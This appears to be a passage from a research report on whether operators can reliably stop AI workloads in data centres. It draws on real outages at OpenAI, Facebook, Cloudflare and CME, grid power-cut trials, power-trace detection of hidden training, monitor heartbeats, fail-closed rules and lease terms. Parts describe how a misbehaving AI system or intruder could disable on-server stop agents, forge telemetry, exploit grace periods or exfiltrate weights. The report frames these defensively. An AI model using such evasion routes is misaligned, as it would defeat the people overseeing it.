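This method works only if staff can reach the control planes. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI's engineers knew which program was bringing down their services but could not remove it, because the program had overloaded the software they needed to do so.

OpenAI runs hundreds of Kubernetes clusters. According to its *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, engineers were installing a telemetry service, which collects measurements of the clusters' health. Its configuration made every server send demanding queries to the Kubernetes API servers, the part of the control plane that receives commands. Each query used more computing resources in a larger cluster, and the largest clusters also had thousands of servers sending queries at once. The problem appeared only in clusters above a certain size, so it did not show up in a trial on a test cluster.

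The effects also took time to appear, because each server kept copies of recent entries from DNS, the directory that turns names into network addresses. Programs in the clusters use DNS to find one another, and DNS depended on the control plane. The copies expired over about 20 minutes, while the installation continued on other clusters.

Alerts went off at 3:13 pm Pacific time, and by 3:16 the engineers had identified the cause. To regain access, they simultaneously shrank the clusters to reduce the number of queries, blocked network access to the administrative interfaces to stop new queries, and gave the API servers more capacity. The first cluster recovered at 4:36, 80 minutes after the diagnosis, and the last at 7:38, nearly four and a half hours after the diagnosis.

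Anyone trying to end a dangerous job in one of those clusters would probably have been locked out too, since the command normally goes through the same API servers. The loss of ChatGPT would not have proved that the job had ended, either. According to OpenAI, the data plane, the servers that do the actual work, can operate largely without the control plane. Customers lost service because programs could not find one another, but a training run whose servers had already connected might have continued.

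Two of OpenAI's planned repairs would have opposite effects on an operator's ability to stop a job. Break-glass access to the API servers in all circumstances would help. Letting the data plane survive longer without the control plane would be good for customers, but it would also lengthen the time a job can run without anyone able to control it. An operator who wants both continuous service and a dependable way to stop jobs needs the emergency access in place first. For the most worrying workloads, the operator could also set the job to end itself after a fixed time without contact, though this would cause more unnecessary shutdowns.

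### Facebook, 4 October 2021

Facebook lost its emergency routes as well as its normal one. During routine maintenance, a command meant to assess spare capacity on the backbone, the private network joining the company's data centres, disconnected all the centres. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but a bug prevented it from doing so (Facebook, 2021).

An automatic rule then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers are programmed to stop advertising their own addresses to the internet if they cannot reach the data centres, since that usually means the local connection is faulty. With the whole backbone down, they all stopped advertising at once, so computers outside Facebook's network could not find them even though they still worked. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, said it was as if someone had "pulled the cables", according to ITPro's *Facebook blames faulty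 configuration change for hours-long outage*.

The loss of DNS broke many of the internal tools engineers would have used to investigate, and the out-of-band network was down along with the main one, so Facebook had to send people to the data centres. Security procedures slowed their entry, and once inside they had to work on equipment designed to be hard to modify even with physical access. ITPro also cites reports that employees could not get into company buildings and conference rooms with their badges.

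Facebook's computers did not all turn off during the outage. Individual data centres reported dips in power use of tens of megawatts, comparable to the whole load of the example site, while Facebook still had machines there to debug and bring back. It restored services gradually because a sudden return of demand could have endangered electrical systems and caused new crashes. Engineers had practised this in "storm" drills that took a data centre or an entire region offline, but no drill had simulated the loss of the whole backbone.

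Facebook concluded that better day-to-day security was worth a slower recovery from a rare accident, which is a reasonable choice for a social network. At an AI site, the same defences could also delay a stop, so the operator should prepare a route that shares as little as possible with the company's main systems. At the example site, this could be a terminal in the control room with a direct connection to the management controllers, its own local accounts, and a printed list of numeric addresses in case DNS is down. The cloud company would have to guard that room closely, and someone on every shift would need a key that opens the door without the badge system.

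Using several suppliers does not guarantee independent routes. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that the three services had overlapping outages on 3 September 2026 and that their providers identified no common cause. The overlap may have been a coincidence, or the services may share a dependency that outsiders cannot see.

### Reducing power on an outside signal

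Electricity companies have a commercial reason to want control over AI workloads, because a data centre that can cut its demand at busy times is easier to connect to the grid. Their trials give the best measurements of how quickly an outside signal can reach the chips.

*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial on 256 Nvidia A100 chips in an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. The trial used Conductor, software from Emerald AI, which employs most of the paper's contributors. On two days in May 2025, when demand on the local grid peaked, Conductor lowered the cluster's power use by 25% over 15 minutes, held it there for three hours and then raised it gradually. It could cap the power of each chip, pause jobs or give them fewer chips. Users had labelled each job by how much slowing it could tolerate, from none ("Flex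 0") to a loss of up to half its average speed ("Flex 3"). Conductor met the power target and kept jobs within those limits in all 33 experiments.

A trial in London in December 2025 tested faster responses on 96 newer Nvidia chips drawing about 130 kilowatts. National Grid, which runs the transmission network in England and Wales, and the research institute EPRI sent 22 requests over five days, some with no warning. Williams and colleagues report that the cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds of a surprise signal modelled on a 2019 lightning strike, and by 40% in about a minute in a separate test. It also held reductions of 10 to 40% for two to ten hours.

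The chips can respond faster than that. *GridPilot* (2026) describes a controller of the same name that lowered the power of three older Nvidia chips 97 milliseconds after a signal from the grid, using a path that bypasses the slower parts of the software. A much larger test may follow at Aurora, a site in Virginia built around Conductor. NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam* gives the site's opening year as 2026 and its planned capacity as nearly 100 MW.

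These results make it plausible that a regulator or an AI developer could send a stop signal from outside and have it take effect within a minute. They do not establish that a forced full stop would work, mainly because Conductor is designed to protect the most important jobs. In Phoenix it left the Flex 0 jobs alone. *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, 2026) reports that during a ten-hour reduction in London, the highest-priority jobs kept 98.8% of their normal performance. An AI developer's most capable model would probably be among the protected jobs, so a cluster could pass all of these tests without slowing the workload that someone most needed to stop.

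The trials also relied on software on the servers to carry out commands. In Phoenix, a program on each server checked for new commands and applied them, and the training software saved a checkpoint when it received a pause command. An intruder or a misbehaving AI system with control of a server could disable that program. A forced stop needs a way to control a server that does not carry out commands, such as through its management controller or its breaker.

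Lower power is also different from less computing. A 30% power cut at the example site would leave 21 MW in use. If power caps produced the cut, all 20,000 chips could still be working, but more slowly. The site's load is about 230 times that of the London cluster. Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius acknowledge that coordinating power and cooling across thousands of chips adds complexity. Each reduction in the trials ended on schedule, so the trials did not test a latched stop.

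In Great Britain, a customer can already get a grid connection sooner by accepting a "non-firm" one, which allows the network operator to cut up to 100% of the customer's demand during faults or heavy loading. The London trial cut demand by no more than 40%, and its organisers present gradual, partial reductions as an alternative to disconnecting a site.

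## Keeping monitoring running when the facility fails

The grid trials sent their signals from outside the building, but whoever sends a stop signal needs measurements to know that something is wrong. Much of the equipment that produces and carries those measurements gets its power from the same building as the AI chips, so a fault can cut off monitoring while a workload keeps running.

### What each kind of data reveals

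Six kinds of data describe an AI workload, and no company at the example site has all of them.

| Data | Who normally has it | What it reveals | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building power and cooling | Landlord | Total load, breaker positions, running generators, temperatures | Which customer or job is using the power |
| Rack power | Landlord and cloud company | Which rows are busy, and whether a power cut has reached them | Which model is running |
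| Server health | Cloud company | How hard each chip is working and often whether it is training a model | The model's weights, its data or its purpose |
| Network flows | Cloud company | Which machines exchange data, how much and when | The content, if the sender encrypts it |
| Job records | Cloud company | The customer, the chips assigned, the start and end times | What the program really does, if its label is wrong |
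| Model inputs and outputs | AI developer | What users ask, what the model answers and which tools it uses | Anything that bypasses the logging, such as a stolen copy running elsewhere |

A fast power meter can pick up the swings in a large training run's power draw, which repeat about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that follows this rhythm as it drifts. In simulated data, the software recognised at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate, when the operator made no attempt to hide them. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%, so a building system that logs load once a minute would be useless for this purpose.

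The software detects a repeating schedule, but some inference jobs also have one, and a battery between the chips and the meter can smooth out the pattern in the power readings. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much hidden computation could have run, given a power trace. Kimpson and colleagues consider total energy a weak limit on computation when the operator is trying to deceive.

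Measurements closer to the chip are more informative. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. Their software used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Nobody has tried this on thousands of chips at once.

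Nvidia chips also report their own temperature, power and memory use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine such readings, taken once a second, to separate training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. About 3% of the other work was misclassified as training. If that rate applied to each chip at the example site, about 600 of the 20,000 chips would appear to be training when all were running inference. The readings also pass through software that the operator controls, and Gargiulo and Kulp warn that such software could forge them or replay old ones.

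*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests that a cloud company can learn something about a customer's workload from what the customer rents, since a large group of chips on a very fast network points to large-scale training. It also cautions that accuracy measured in research may not hold for the largest AI workloads in production. Network records are also limited, because they would show 2 terabytes leaving the example site but not whether the data was a model's weights or a video archive.

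An observer can tell from most of this data what sort of work is running. To notice that a model is misbehaving, someone usually needs its inputs and outputs, so the logging has to work.

### Cloudflare, 2 November 2023

In 2023 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for other companies' websites, lost its logging for nearly two days while its main service kept running. *Post mortem on the Cloudflare Control Plane and Analytics Outage* (Prince, 2023) is the chief executive's account. Cloudflare handled traffic from data centres in hundreds of cities, but ran its control plane and analytics mainly from three data centres around Hillsboro, Oregon. These three sites continuously copied data to one another in a "high availability cluster", so that if one failed the others could carry on. Cloudflare had deliberately left logging out of the cluster. It expected logs to queue at the edge of its network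 if the logging site went down, and it considered late analytics acceptable.

Flexential was the landlord of the largest site. The building had more than one utility feed, ten generators and UPS batteries that were supposed to last about ten minutes, so its power supply was much like the example site's. Its design had earned a Tier III certificate before construction.

| Time (UTC) | Event, according to Prince |
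|---|---|
| 08:50 | Unplanned maintenance by the utility, Portland General Electric (PGE), shuts down one feed; Flexential runs its generators alongside the remaining feed |
| About 11:40 | A ground fault (current escaping to earth) occurs on a PGE transformer; protective equipment disconnects the supply and shuts down all ten generators |
| 11:44 | Batteries begin to fail, and the two routers connecting Cloudflare's equipment to the outside go offline |
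| 12:01 | By now every customer in the building has lost power |
| 12:28 | Flexential sends Cloudflare its first message |
| 12:48 | The generators restart and power returns to parts of the building |
| 13:40 | Cloudflare decides to move the missing services to Europe |
| 17:57 | The services moved to Europe are stable |
| 22:48 | Flexential has restored both feeds and replaced faulty breakers on Cloudflare's circuits |
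| 04:25 on 4 November | Cloudflare has restored all services |

For almost three hours before the ground fault, Cloudflare's servers ran normally although the building had lost one of its power feeds. None of the company's tools could detect that the power source had changed. Prince writes that, with a warning, Cloudflare would have had a team watch the site closely and moved dependent services elsewhere.

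When the routers went offline, engineers could not reach them even through out-of-band management, so Cloudflare sent people to the building. Flexential's message arrived 44 minutes after the routers went offline and gave the start of the problem as about 12:00, twenty minutes after the generators had stopped. Tenants also shared information on the public Outages mailing list. In the thread *Dreamhost MySQL outage?* (2023), a Cloudflare engineer reported a full power outage, and another tenant later wrote that about 70 racks were still without power.

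Customers' traffic kept flowing throughout, but most customers could not get their raw logs for the nearly 41 hours of the outage. Those who had arranged for Cloudflare to send them logs never received most of the entries from that period, and some analytics data has permanent gaps. An AI service handling 3,600 requests a second, like the one with copies at the example site, East and West, would answer about 530 million requests in that time.

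Leaving logging out of the cluster also disrupted the control plane. Two log-processing services ran only in the Flexential building, and services that were supposed to keep running if that building failed depended on them.

Cloudflare's traffic kept flowing because it also ran through many other sites. The closer comparison is an inference service with copies at several sites that all send their logs to one, since a training run confined to the Hillsboro building would have stopped when the power failed. Even a single-site workload could have run unmonitored for a while, because the last batteries failed up to 17 minutes after Cloudflare lost its routers, and any chips they were supplying would have kept computing until then.

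The outage does not contradict the site's Tier III design certificate, which neither covers the finished building nor rules out interruptions from unexpected faults.

### Disputed parts of the account

Prince calls his explanation of what happened after the first feed failed "informed speculation". He suspects that PGE's maintenance caused the ground fault, and suggests that Flexential may have kept the generators running alongside the grid as part of a PGE programme. PGE's *Expanding Critical Tools to Maintain Grid Reliability* (2024) describes that programme, which lets the utility use customers' backup generators for up to 50 hours a year. Flexential (2025) lists the programme among the benefits of a Hillsboro site, but this does not establish whether the programme was active on the night of the outage.

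Flexential's chief operating officer, Ryan Mallory, declined to answer that question when the trade publication DCD asked. He also said he did not know where Cloudflare's claim about faulty breakers came from. Flexential was still investigating, and planned to share the results with its customers but not the public. Data Center Frontier's *Cloudflare Outage* notes that the company had not confirmed the chain of events.

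Elevate Technology Group (2023), another tenant, published a timeline that came partly from an unnamed third party, apparently Flexential. Its times are in Pacific time and are converted to UTC here by adding seven hours. According to the timeline, generators were running by 07:05, an hour and 45 minutes before the start time that Prince gives, and the batteries ran out between 11:46 and 12:01, 6 to 21 minutes after the fault. Prince says the batteries began to fail after four minutes.

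DreamHost, a web-hosting company in the same building, got its first alarm at 11:41 from monitoring it ran outside the building, according to its *About Last Thursday…*. That was one minute after the fault and about 46 minutes before the landlord notified tenants. The early alarm supports Prince's account, because some tenants' equipment evidently failed before the time Elevate gives for the first battery. The building had several UPS systems, and batteries of different ages or with different loads would have run out at different times. A planner should therefore use the shortest measured time rather than a single figure for the whole building.

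What happened to the breakers remains unresolved. DreamHost's *Burning Breakers, Cow Field Fixes, and the FBI*, a later and more informal retelling, describes an electrical surge that burned out a bank of them. This fits Cloudflare's claim that breakers were damaged, but it is weak support because the retelling attributes the surge to the return of the first feed, an explanation no other account gives.

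Prince also heard unofficially that the overnight staff were security guards and a technician with a week on the job. Elevate's timeline lists an on-call engineer arriving at 07:14 UTC. Both could be true if the engineer left before the ground fault. Prince and DreamHost both say the door-access system lost power, which would have delayed anyone arriving to help and probably interrupted the record of who entered.

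### Cloudflare, 26 March 2024

Less than five months later, Cloudflare's equipment in the same building lost all power again. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Hartman (2024), in *Major data center power failure (again)*, report that four switchboards failed at 14:58 UTC, cutting both power paths to the equipment. The boards' breakers reportedly had trip settings too low for the load, and when one or more tripped, the remaining boards failed too. The utility feed, generators and UPS upstream kept working, so a landlord who checked only the power sources would have found nothing wrong.

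Cloudflare had spent the intervening months making its control plane less dependent on the building. This time the control plane recovered without human help by 15:05, seven minutes after the failure. Log delivery continued. The company had also rebuilt the system that sends logs to customers so that it could run from other Portland sites, with a standby in Amsterdam.

Analytics still depended on the failed site and did not fully return until later that day. Prince and colleagues acknowledge that customers need analytics to check on attacks and see what their firewalls are blocking. An AI operator in the same position could send a command within minutes to end a job, but might wait hours for data confirming that the job had stopped.

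This account also comes mainly from Cloudflare. Flexential never publicly mentioned the second outage, according to DCD's *Cloudflare suffers second power outage at Flexential data center in Oregon* (2024).

### Making the monitor as reliable as the workload

Monitoring needs to be at least as reliable as the workload it covers. If an AI service can survive the loss of a building, its monitoring, including the log storage and the screen someone is watching, has to survive that loss too. An operator can check this by listing every fault the workload is designed to survive and asking whether the monitoring would also survive it.

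At the example site, the sensors and the equipment that sends their readings should have batteries that outlast those supplying the racks. The separate small UPS for the cameras and door locks could also power the monitoring. If the site has a 150 MWh storage battery, which could run the racks for five hours, the UPS would need to last that long too.

The monitoring also needs its own network connection, because the failure of two routers can cut off both a site's data traffic and its out-of-band management. A mobile or satellite link would be too slow for full logs but could carry alarms. The people and computers receiving the alarms should be in another building.

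A landlord can cheaply provide the warning that Cloudflare didn't get by giving tenants a read-only signal from each transfer switch and generator controller, so that they learn within seconds when the source of power changes. The lease should also require the landlord to phone them. Extra monitoring software needs limits on the computing resources it can use, because it can bring down the control plane, as OpenAI's telemetry service did.

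### Log buffers

A log buffer stores entries near the workload until the connection to the main log store returns. If the AI developer records 20 kilobytes for each of the 1,200 requests a second that the example site handles, the buffer receives 24 megabytes a second, or about 2 terabytes a day. Storing 72 hours of entries, well beyond the length of Cloudflare's 41-hour outage, would take 6.2 terabytes, which fits on one or two ordinary drives. The buffer should write to disk so that entries survive a power cut, and it should run on a separate machine that refuses requests to delete entries, in case an intruder or the AI system gains control of the workload's server.

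A later incident at Cloudflare shows the risk of sizing a buffer only for normal log volumes. On 14 November 2024, Cloudflare lost about 55% of the logs it would normally have sent to customers over about three and a half hours (Herre, 2024, *Cloudflare incident on November 14, 2024, resulting in lost logs*). The cause was a bug that gave the log-forwarding program a blank configuration, not a power failure. Tech Monitor reports that the resulting surge in data raised the demand for buffers fortyfold and overwhelmed the system. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the latest Cloudflare public incident write-up* (2024) quotes Cloudflare's admission that it had built protection against such an overload but had not configured it, and lists the program's fail-open behaviour among the contributing factors. A fortyfold increase in data would fill the example site's 72-hour buffer in less than two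 hours.

Even a perfect buffer only preserves a record. While the connection is down, nobody is reading the log, and the workload is unwatched.

### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a signal that the monitor sends at regular intervals to confirm that it is working. If the example site's monitor sends one every 10 seconds and the receiving system raises an alarm after three are missed, staff learn of a failure within about 30 seconds.

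A monitor can send every heartbeat and still detect nothing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a monitor that learned the electrical pattern of one chip's permitted work and raised an alarm at anything else. With complete reference recordings, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds. Kimpson then trained the monitor on only one kind of permitted work but included idle time in the recordings that set its alarm threshold. Idle time differed so much from the training data that it pushed the threshold too high, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes. Neither version raised a false alarm on permitted inference, so an operator watching that work could not have told them apart.

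Testing both versions on a sample of known training revealed the difference. The working monitor flagged all of it, and the blind one flagged 0.17%. Kimpson calls this test a positive control. It can miss a partial failure, so the test samples need to vary. In another experiment, a few training samples in the recordings used to set the threshold stopped the monitor from detecting one disguised form of training, but it still flagged more than 99.66% of ordinary training.

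At the example site, the developer could send the model a harmless request that breaks a monitoring rule every hour, and check that an alert reaches the person on duty. This would test every step from the log to the on-screen alert. If a fault stopped the monitor from detecting such requests but didn't interrupt its heartbeat, someone would notice within an hour, and after half an hour on average.

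### Fail-closed or fail-open

When the heartbeat stops, the workload can either stop too (fail-closed) or continue unmonitored (fail-open). Cloudflare's customers faced the drawbacks of both on 18 November 2025, during an outage that blocked many visitors to OpenAI's websites. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces the outage to a change in a database's permissions, which led to error pages on customers' sites. The fault involved a file used to detect bots, so a feature meant to protect customers' traffic blocked it. Some customers restored their sites by routing around Cloudflare, but security experts warned that this may have exposed them to attacks that Cloudflare normally blocks (Krebs on Security, 2025).

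Under the new approach that Cloudflare described in May 2026, a system that cannot read a new configuration keeps using the last good one, which the company calls "fail stale". If no good configuration exists, the system fails open or closed. Engineers choose which in advance, based on whether a reduced service is better than none, and bot detection is now set to fail open.

Failing open is sensible for a website, where a few hours of unwanted bots do limited harm. For an AI workload its operator considers dangerous, failing open gives anyone who wants to avoid the monitor a reason to break it. Failing closed lets the same person shut down the service, but that is usually less harmful. Less worrying workloads could use an equivalent of "fail stale", in which existing jobs continue but the control plane accepts no new jobs and grants no new permissions until the monitor returns.

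A fail-closed rule needs a timer inside the building. If a remote system has to send the stop command, the network failure that cuts off the monitor can also block the command. The timer could run on the out-of-band network and switch the servers off through their management controllers when heartbeats stop arriving.

### Grace periods at the example site

A grace period is how long a workload may run without a working monitor before it has to stop. To compare the options, suppose the example site's monitor fails 30 times a year while the AI chips keep running. Twenty-four failures are 2-minute restarts, five are 30-minute faults, and one is a 6-hour outage. The monitor is therefore down for 9.3 hours a year and works about 99.9% of the time.

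If an outage is shorter than the grace period, the workload runs unwatched for the whole outage and continues afterwards. If the outage is longer, the workload runs unwatched for the grace period and then stops. With a grace period of 5 minutes, the short restarts add 48 unwatched minutes and the six longer outages add 5 minutes each, for a total of 78 minutes.

The table counts each stop as false because the fault was in the monitor, not the workload. Each stop idles the chips until the monitor returns and then loses another hour and a half: half an hour of work done since the last checkpoint and an hour to restart. The dollar figures are based on 20,000 chips each earning $2 an hour.

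| Rule | Unwatched hours a year | False stops a year | Hours of site computing lost | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-open | 9.3 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Stop after 45 minutes | 4.1 | 1 | 6.8 | $270,000 |
| Stop after 5 minutes | 1.3 | 6 | 17 | $680,000 |
| Stop after 30 seconds | 0.25 | 30 | 54 | $2.2 million |

The failure pattern is invented, so a real operator should use the site's own records. The result depends mostly on how many failures are brief. Here, extending the grace period from 30 seconds to 5 minutes prevents 24 false stops but adds about one unwatched hour a year. Extending it from 1 second to 1 minute would prevent none, because every failure lasts at least 2 minutes. Five minutes is also long enough to save a checkpoint before stopping, which would reduce the loss further.

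Five minutes is too long if the main fear is theft. A 100-gigabit connection can send 3.75 terabytes in that time, almost two copies of the 2-terabyte model. The developer could have the site respond in stages, limiting outgoing traffic to 1 gigabit a second when the heartbeat has been missing for 30 seconds and ending the job after 5 minutes. At 1 gigabit a second, sending out the whole model would take nearly four and a half hours. The users' traffic would need only about a fifth of that capacity if each answer is no larger than the 20-kilobyte log entry.

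An intruder could also exploit the grace period by disabling the monitor for 4 minutes, restoring it for 1 minute and repeating the cycle. The workload would then run unwatched 80% of the time without ever having to stop. Requiring the workload to stop after a total of 10 unwatched minutes in any day would end it during the third interruption, but still allow an occasional two-minute restart of the monitor.

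A second monitor reduces both the unwatched time and the false stops. If two identical monitors failed independently, both would be down at the same time for about 36 seconds a year. But if 12% of each one's downtime came from causes that disabled both, the same fraction as for the breakers, that time would rise to about 1.1 hours. The second monitor should therefore be in another building, with different software and a different network supplier.

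## Dividing authority between landlord, tenant and AI developer

An alarm is useful only if it reaches someone who is able and allowed to act on it. Whether the three companies at the example site could carry out a stop together depends on who runs each part of the site and on the contracts between them.

### Four ownership arrangements

In an owner-operated data centre, one company owns the building, runs the power and cooling, and uses the computers for its own models, so a single executive can order any kind of stop. But the electricians and the people monitoring the models may work in departments that have little contact, and the owner may have hired a contractor to run the building.

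In a wholesale lease, a tenant rents a whole building or several halls and installs its own computers. For example, under the lease in Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025), the cloud company CoreWeave rents a building with six 25 MW halls at Ellendale, North Dakota. The landlord maintains the UPS, the backup power, the liquid cooling and the units that distribute power to the racks. Other leases may divide the work differently. TeraWulf leases "all structures, equipment, facilities and fixtures" on part of its campus in upstate New York to the cloud company Fluidstack (TeraWulf, 2025), so an assessor there would need to ask whose staff operate the breakers.

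In retail colocation, the landlord rents racks or fenced cages in a shared hall to many customers, each with a set amount of power. The landlord can usually cut off one customer's power without disturbing the others.

In a layered deal, the AI developer, the cloud company, the building's operator and its owner are separate companies. Ellendale may have several of these layers. Epoch AI lists CoreWeave as the owner of the chips there and OpenAI, marked "speculative", as the user. Under the lease, CoreWeave also doesn't need the landlord's consent to bring in customers with their own equipment.

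The utility can also have some control over the site. According to the North Dakota Public Service Commission, the local utility agreed to supply up to 180 MW to an Applied Digital site at Ellendale, with only 5% of it guaranteed at first. The utility can curtail the rest in any emergency on the regional grid, with no annual limit on hours and without needing to know what the computers are doing.

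### The Stargate campus in Abilene

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is a much larger layered deal. Crusoe (2024), an AI infrastructure company, announced a $3.4 billion joint venture with the investment firms Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure to develop more than 200 MW of capacity there, on a campus that Lancium owns. A second phase expanded the venture to $15 billion and the plan to eight buildings and 1.2 GW, according to RCR Wireless' *Crusoe secures $11.6bn for OpenAI's Stargate DC in Texas*. That is forty times the load of the example site.

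Press reports describe the rest of the chain. According to one that the technology blogger Siegler quoted in 2025, Oracle leases the site for 15 years, buys about 400,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for it, and leases the computing power to OpenAI. An earlier Data Center Dynamics article described Microsoft as a reported go-between for Oracle and OpenAI, which would have added another company to the chain.

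On this account, an OpenAI engineer who wanted to cut the power at the Abilene site would have to ask Oracle, which would have to ask the joint venture. Two of the venture's three partners are investment firms that probably don't employ electricians, so knowing who owns the site is not enough to determine who could open a breaker at night.

### Who can do what at the example site

The table shows what each company at the example site can physically do, whatever its contracts permit. It assumes that the landlord controls the rooms where outside cables enter the building. At Ellendale, all of CoreWeave's connections to outside carriers must run through two such rooms.

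| Action | Landlord | Cloud company | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the workload | Sees only power use and temperatures | Sees which customer is using which servers, and how busy they are | Sees the model's inputs, outputs and purpose |
| End the job | Cannot, except by cutting power | Can, through the control plane or by switching off servers | Can, if the control plane accepts its request |
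| Isolate the network | Can unplug the whole building from outside carriers | Can isolate individual servers | Can close only the connections its own software makes |
| Open a breaker | Can open any breaker | Has to ask the landlord | Has to ask the cloud company, which asks the landlord |
| Enter the hall | Can; it runs the locks | Can, at any hour | Can enter only as the cloud company's guest |
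| Authorise a restart | Controls the power | Controls the servers and the control plane | Controls the job |

The company that can see the workload cannot reach the breakers. This matters little while the control plane works, because the developer can end its own job. If the control plane fails or nobody trusts it, the developer has to rely on the landlord and the tenant to stop the job.

Suppose that happens at 2:00 am. The developer's engineer takes 10 minutes to reach the cloud company's duty manager, who takes 15 minutes to identify the racks involved and another 10 to reach the landlord. The landlord's engineer then spends 30 minutes checking that the request is genuine. In this invented example, 65 minutes pass before anyone touches a breaker.

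The number of breakers an electrician must open to stop a job depends on where the cloud company has put it. Suppose the job runs on 500 of the site's 2,500 servers, which are divided into ten sections, each with its own A and B breakers. If the job fills two sections, an electrician can turn off its servers by opening four breakers in about four minutes. If the control plane has spread the job across all ten sections, the electrician would have to open all 20 breakers, which would also turn off 2,000 servers that other customers are using.

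The last row of the table applies after a shutdown. If only the landlord has locked off equipment, a complaint from the cloud company's night manager may be enough to get the power restored.

### Contract terms on power and emergencies

A lease may forbid a landlord to cut a tenant's power, even if the landlord is physically able to. Under its Ellendale lease, Applied Digital needs CoreWeave's consent to take any action that would reduce the electricity it must provide. The lease also promises "quiet enjoyment", a standard term meaning the landlord will not hinder the tenant's use of the space. A landlord who cut the power at an AI developer's request would probably breach both terms unless the tenant had agreed to the cut or asked for it.

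The lease's restrictions on how CoreWeave may use the building offer little help to someone who wants to stop a model. They prohibit damaging the property and interfering with communication signals. CoreWeave must also obey the law, including government orders, but the lease has no rule against running a dangerous model.

Colocation contracts can let the landlord suspend power for reasons unrelated to what the computers are running. Verizon, which resells space in Equinix's data centres, gives a customer that draws more than its agreed power 72 hours to reduce it (Verizon, 2024). After that, Verizon may charge double for the excess or suspend the power. This clause would not apply to a dangerous model running within the agreed power limit.

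Emergency terms are more promising, depending on how a lease defines an emergency. The definition in Temple Green Data's *Amended and Restated Datacenter Lease* (2022), for a site in Texas, covers situations in which a reasonable person would think immediate action necessary to preserve the building, to protect its occupants "or other persons", or to avoid suspending a necessary service. A landlord could argue that "other persons" includes the victims of a cyberattack that a model is carrying out, but the tenant could argue that avoiding a suspension of service means keeping the power on. The definition was probably written with fires and floods in mind, and a landlord would be taking a risk by relying on it to shut down an AI workload.

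Some of the Ellendale terms would help CoreWeave prepare for a stop. It can request a change to the landlord's maintenance and testing schedule if it does so at least 30 days before the next scheduled task and pays the extra cost. It could use this right to ask for breaker tests. It can also take over the landlord's contract with the electricity company, if that company agrees. CoreWeave could then ask the company to disconnect the site, though this would do little while backup power was running.

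Inspection rights would also help. Equinix's terms with Transport for London provide for audits involving the customer, its outside auditors, or a regulator with authority over it. An AI developer that rents servers through a cloud company is not Equinix's customer, so it would need the cloud company to pass on this right.

### Notices, liability and the cloud contract

Formal notices under the Ellendale lease are too slow for an emergency. The parties can deliver them by hand, by overnight courier, or by email with a courier copy to follow within 24 hours. A notice that a courier collects on a Friday takes effect on Monday. An email takes effect on the day it is sent, but notices to the landlord go to its general counsel, who is unlikely to be in the control room at night.

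The lease's financial terms are less of an obstacle to a stop than the promise to maintain power. Neither party can claim lost profits or other indirect losses from the other. At $2 per chip per hour, an hour's stop at the example site would cost $40,000 in lost computing, but under a similar clause, the cloud company could not recover this from the landlord as lost profit. A breach by the Ellendale landlord also becomes a formal default only if it continues for a set number of days after written notice, so a mistaken one-hour cut would end long before it became a default. The lease makes it harder to keep a workload off than to turn it off, because a stop lasting weeks without the tenant's consent could become a default.

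The landlord's full exposure also depends on a separate schedule covering interruptions to essential services, where a lease typically sets out service credits (rent reductions for outages). The public filing omits that schedule and redacts the liability caps.

Service credits compensate the tenant for an unwanted outage. If CoreWeave, as the tenant, wants a shutdown, its landlord loses little, because the rent is based on the power CoreWeave has reserved, even when that power goes unused. If CoreWeave ended the lease early for its own convenience, it would owe all the remaining rent.

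The AI developer is in the weakest position, because the Ellendale landlord has obligations only to its tenant. If OpenAI is using CoreWeave's chips there, it has no right under the lease to order a power cut and would have to rely on its contract with CoreWeave.

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI covers "bare metal" computing, in which the customer rents whole physical servers and typically controls more of the software than in an ordinary cloud service. That can make it easier for the developer to end its own jobs, but harder for the cloud company to see or control them. Both this agreement and a contract between CoreWeave and Meta include an acceptable use policy, which lists prohibited uses. A cloud company would most likely find grounds to suspend a customer in such a policy. But a developer whose model misbehaves despite its instructions may not have broken any rule,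 so the contract should cover that case separately.

### The CME outage

In November 2025, a cooling failure at a data centre in Aurora, Illinois, stopped trading at CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges. CME had sold the data centre to CyrusOne in 2016 and leased it back on a 15-year lease. CyrusOne was responsible for the cooling, while CME decided whether to move its markets to a backup site.

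Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025) draws on a confidential report about the cause of the CME outage. *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) describes the halt in trading, and The Financial Express' *Global futures reopen after exchange operator CME hit by hours-long outage* (2025) gives the time trading resumed.

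| Time (US Central) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 November | Site staff and contractors prepare the cooling towers for cold weather without following procedure |
| 27 November, 4:19 am | CyrusOne first warns its clients, including CME |
| 27 November, 8:41 pm | CME tells its customers that its markets have halted |
| 28 November, by 7:35 am | Trading in currencies, share futures and bond futures has resumed |

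More than 16 hours passed between the warning and the halt notice. Bloomberg reports about 12 hours between the first problems and the outage, but the period in its headline ends at the opening of the markets, which may explain the difference.

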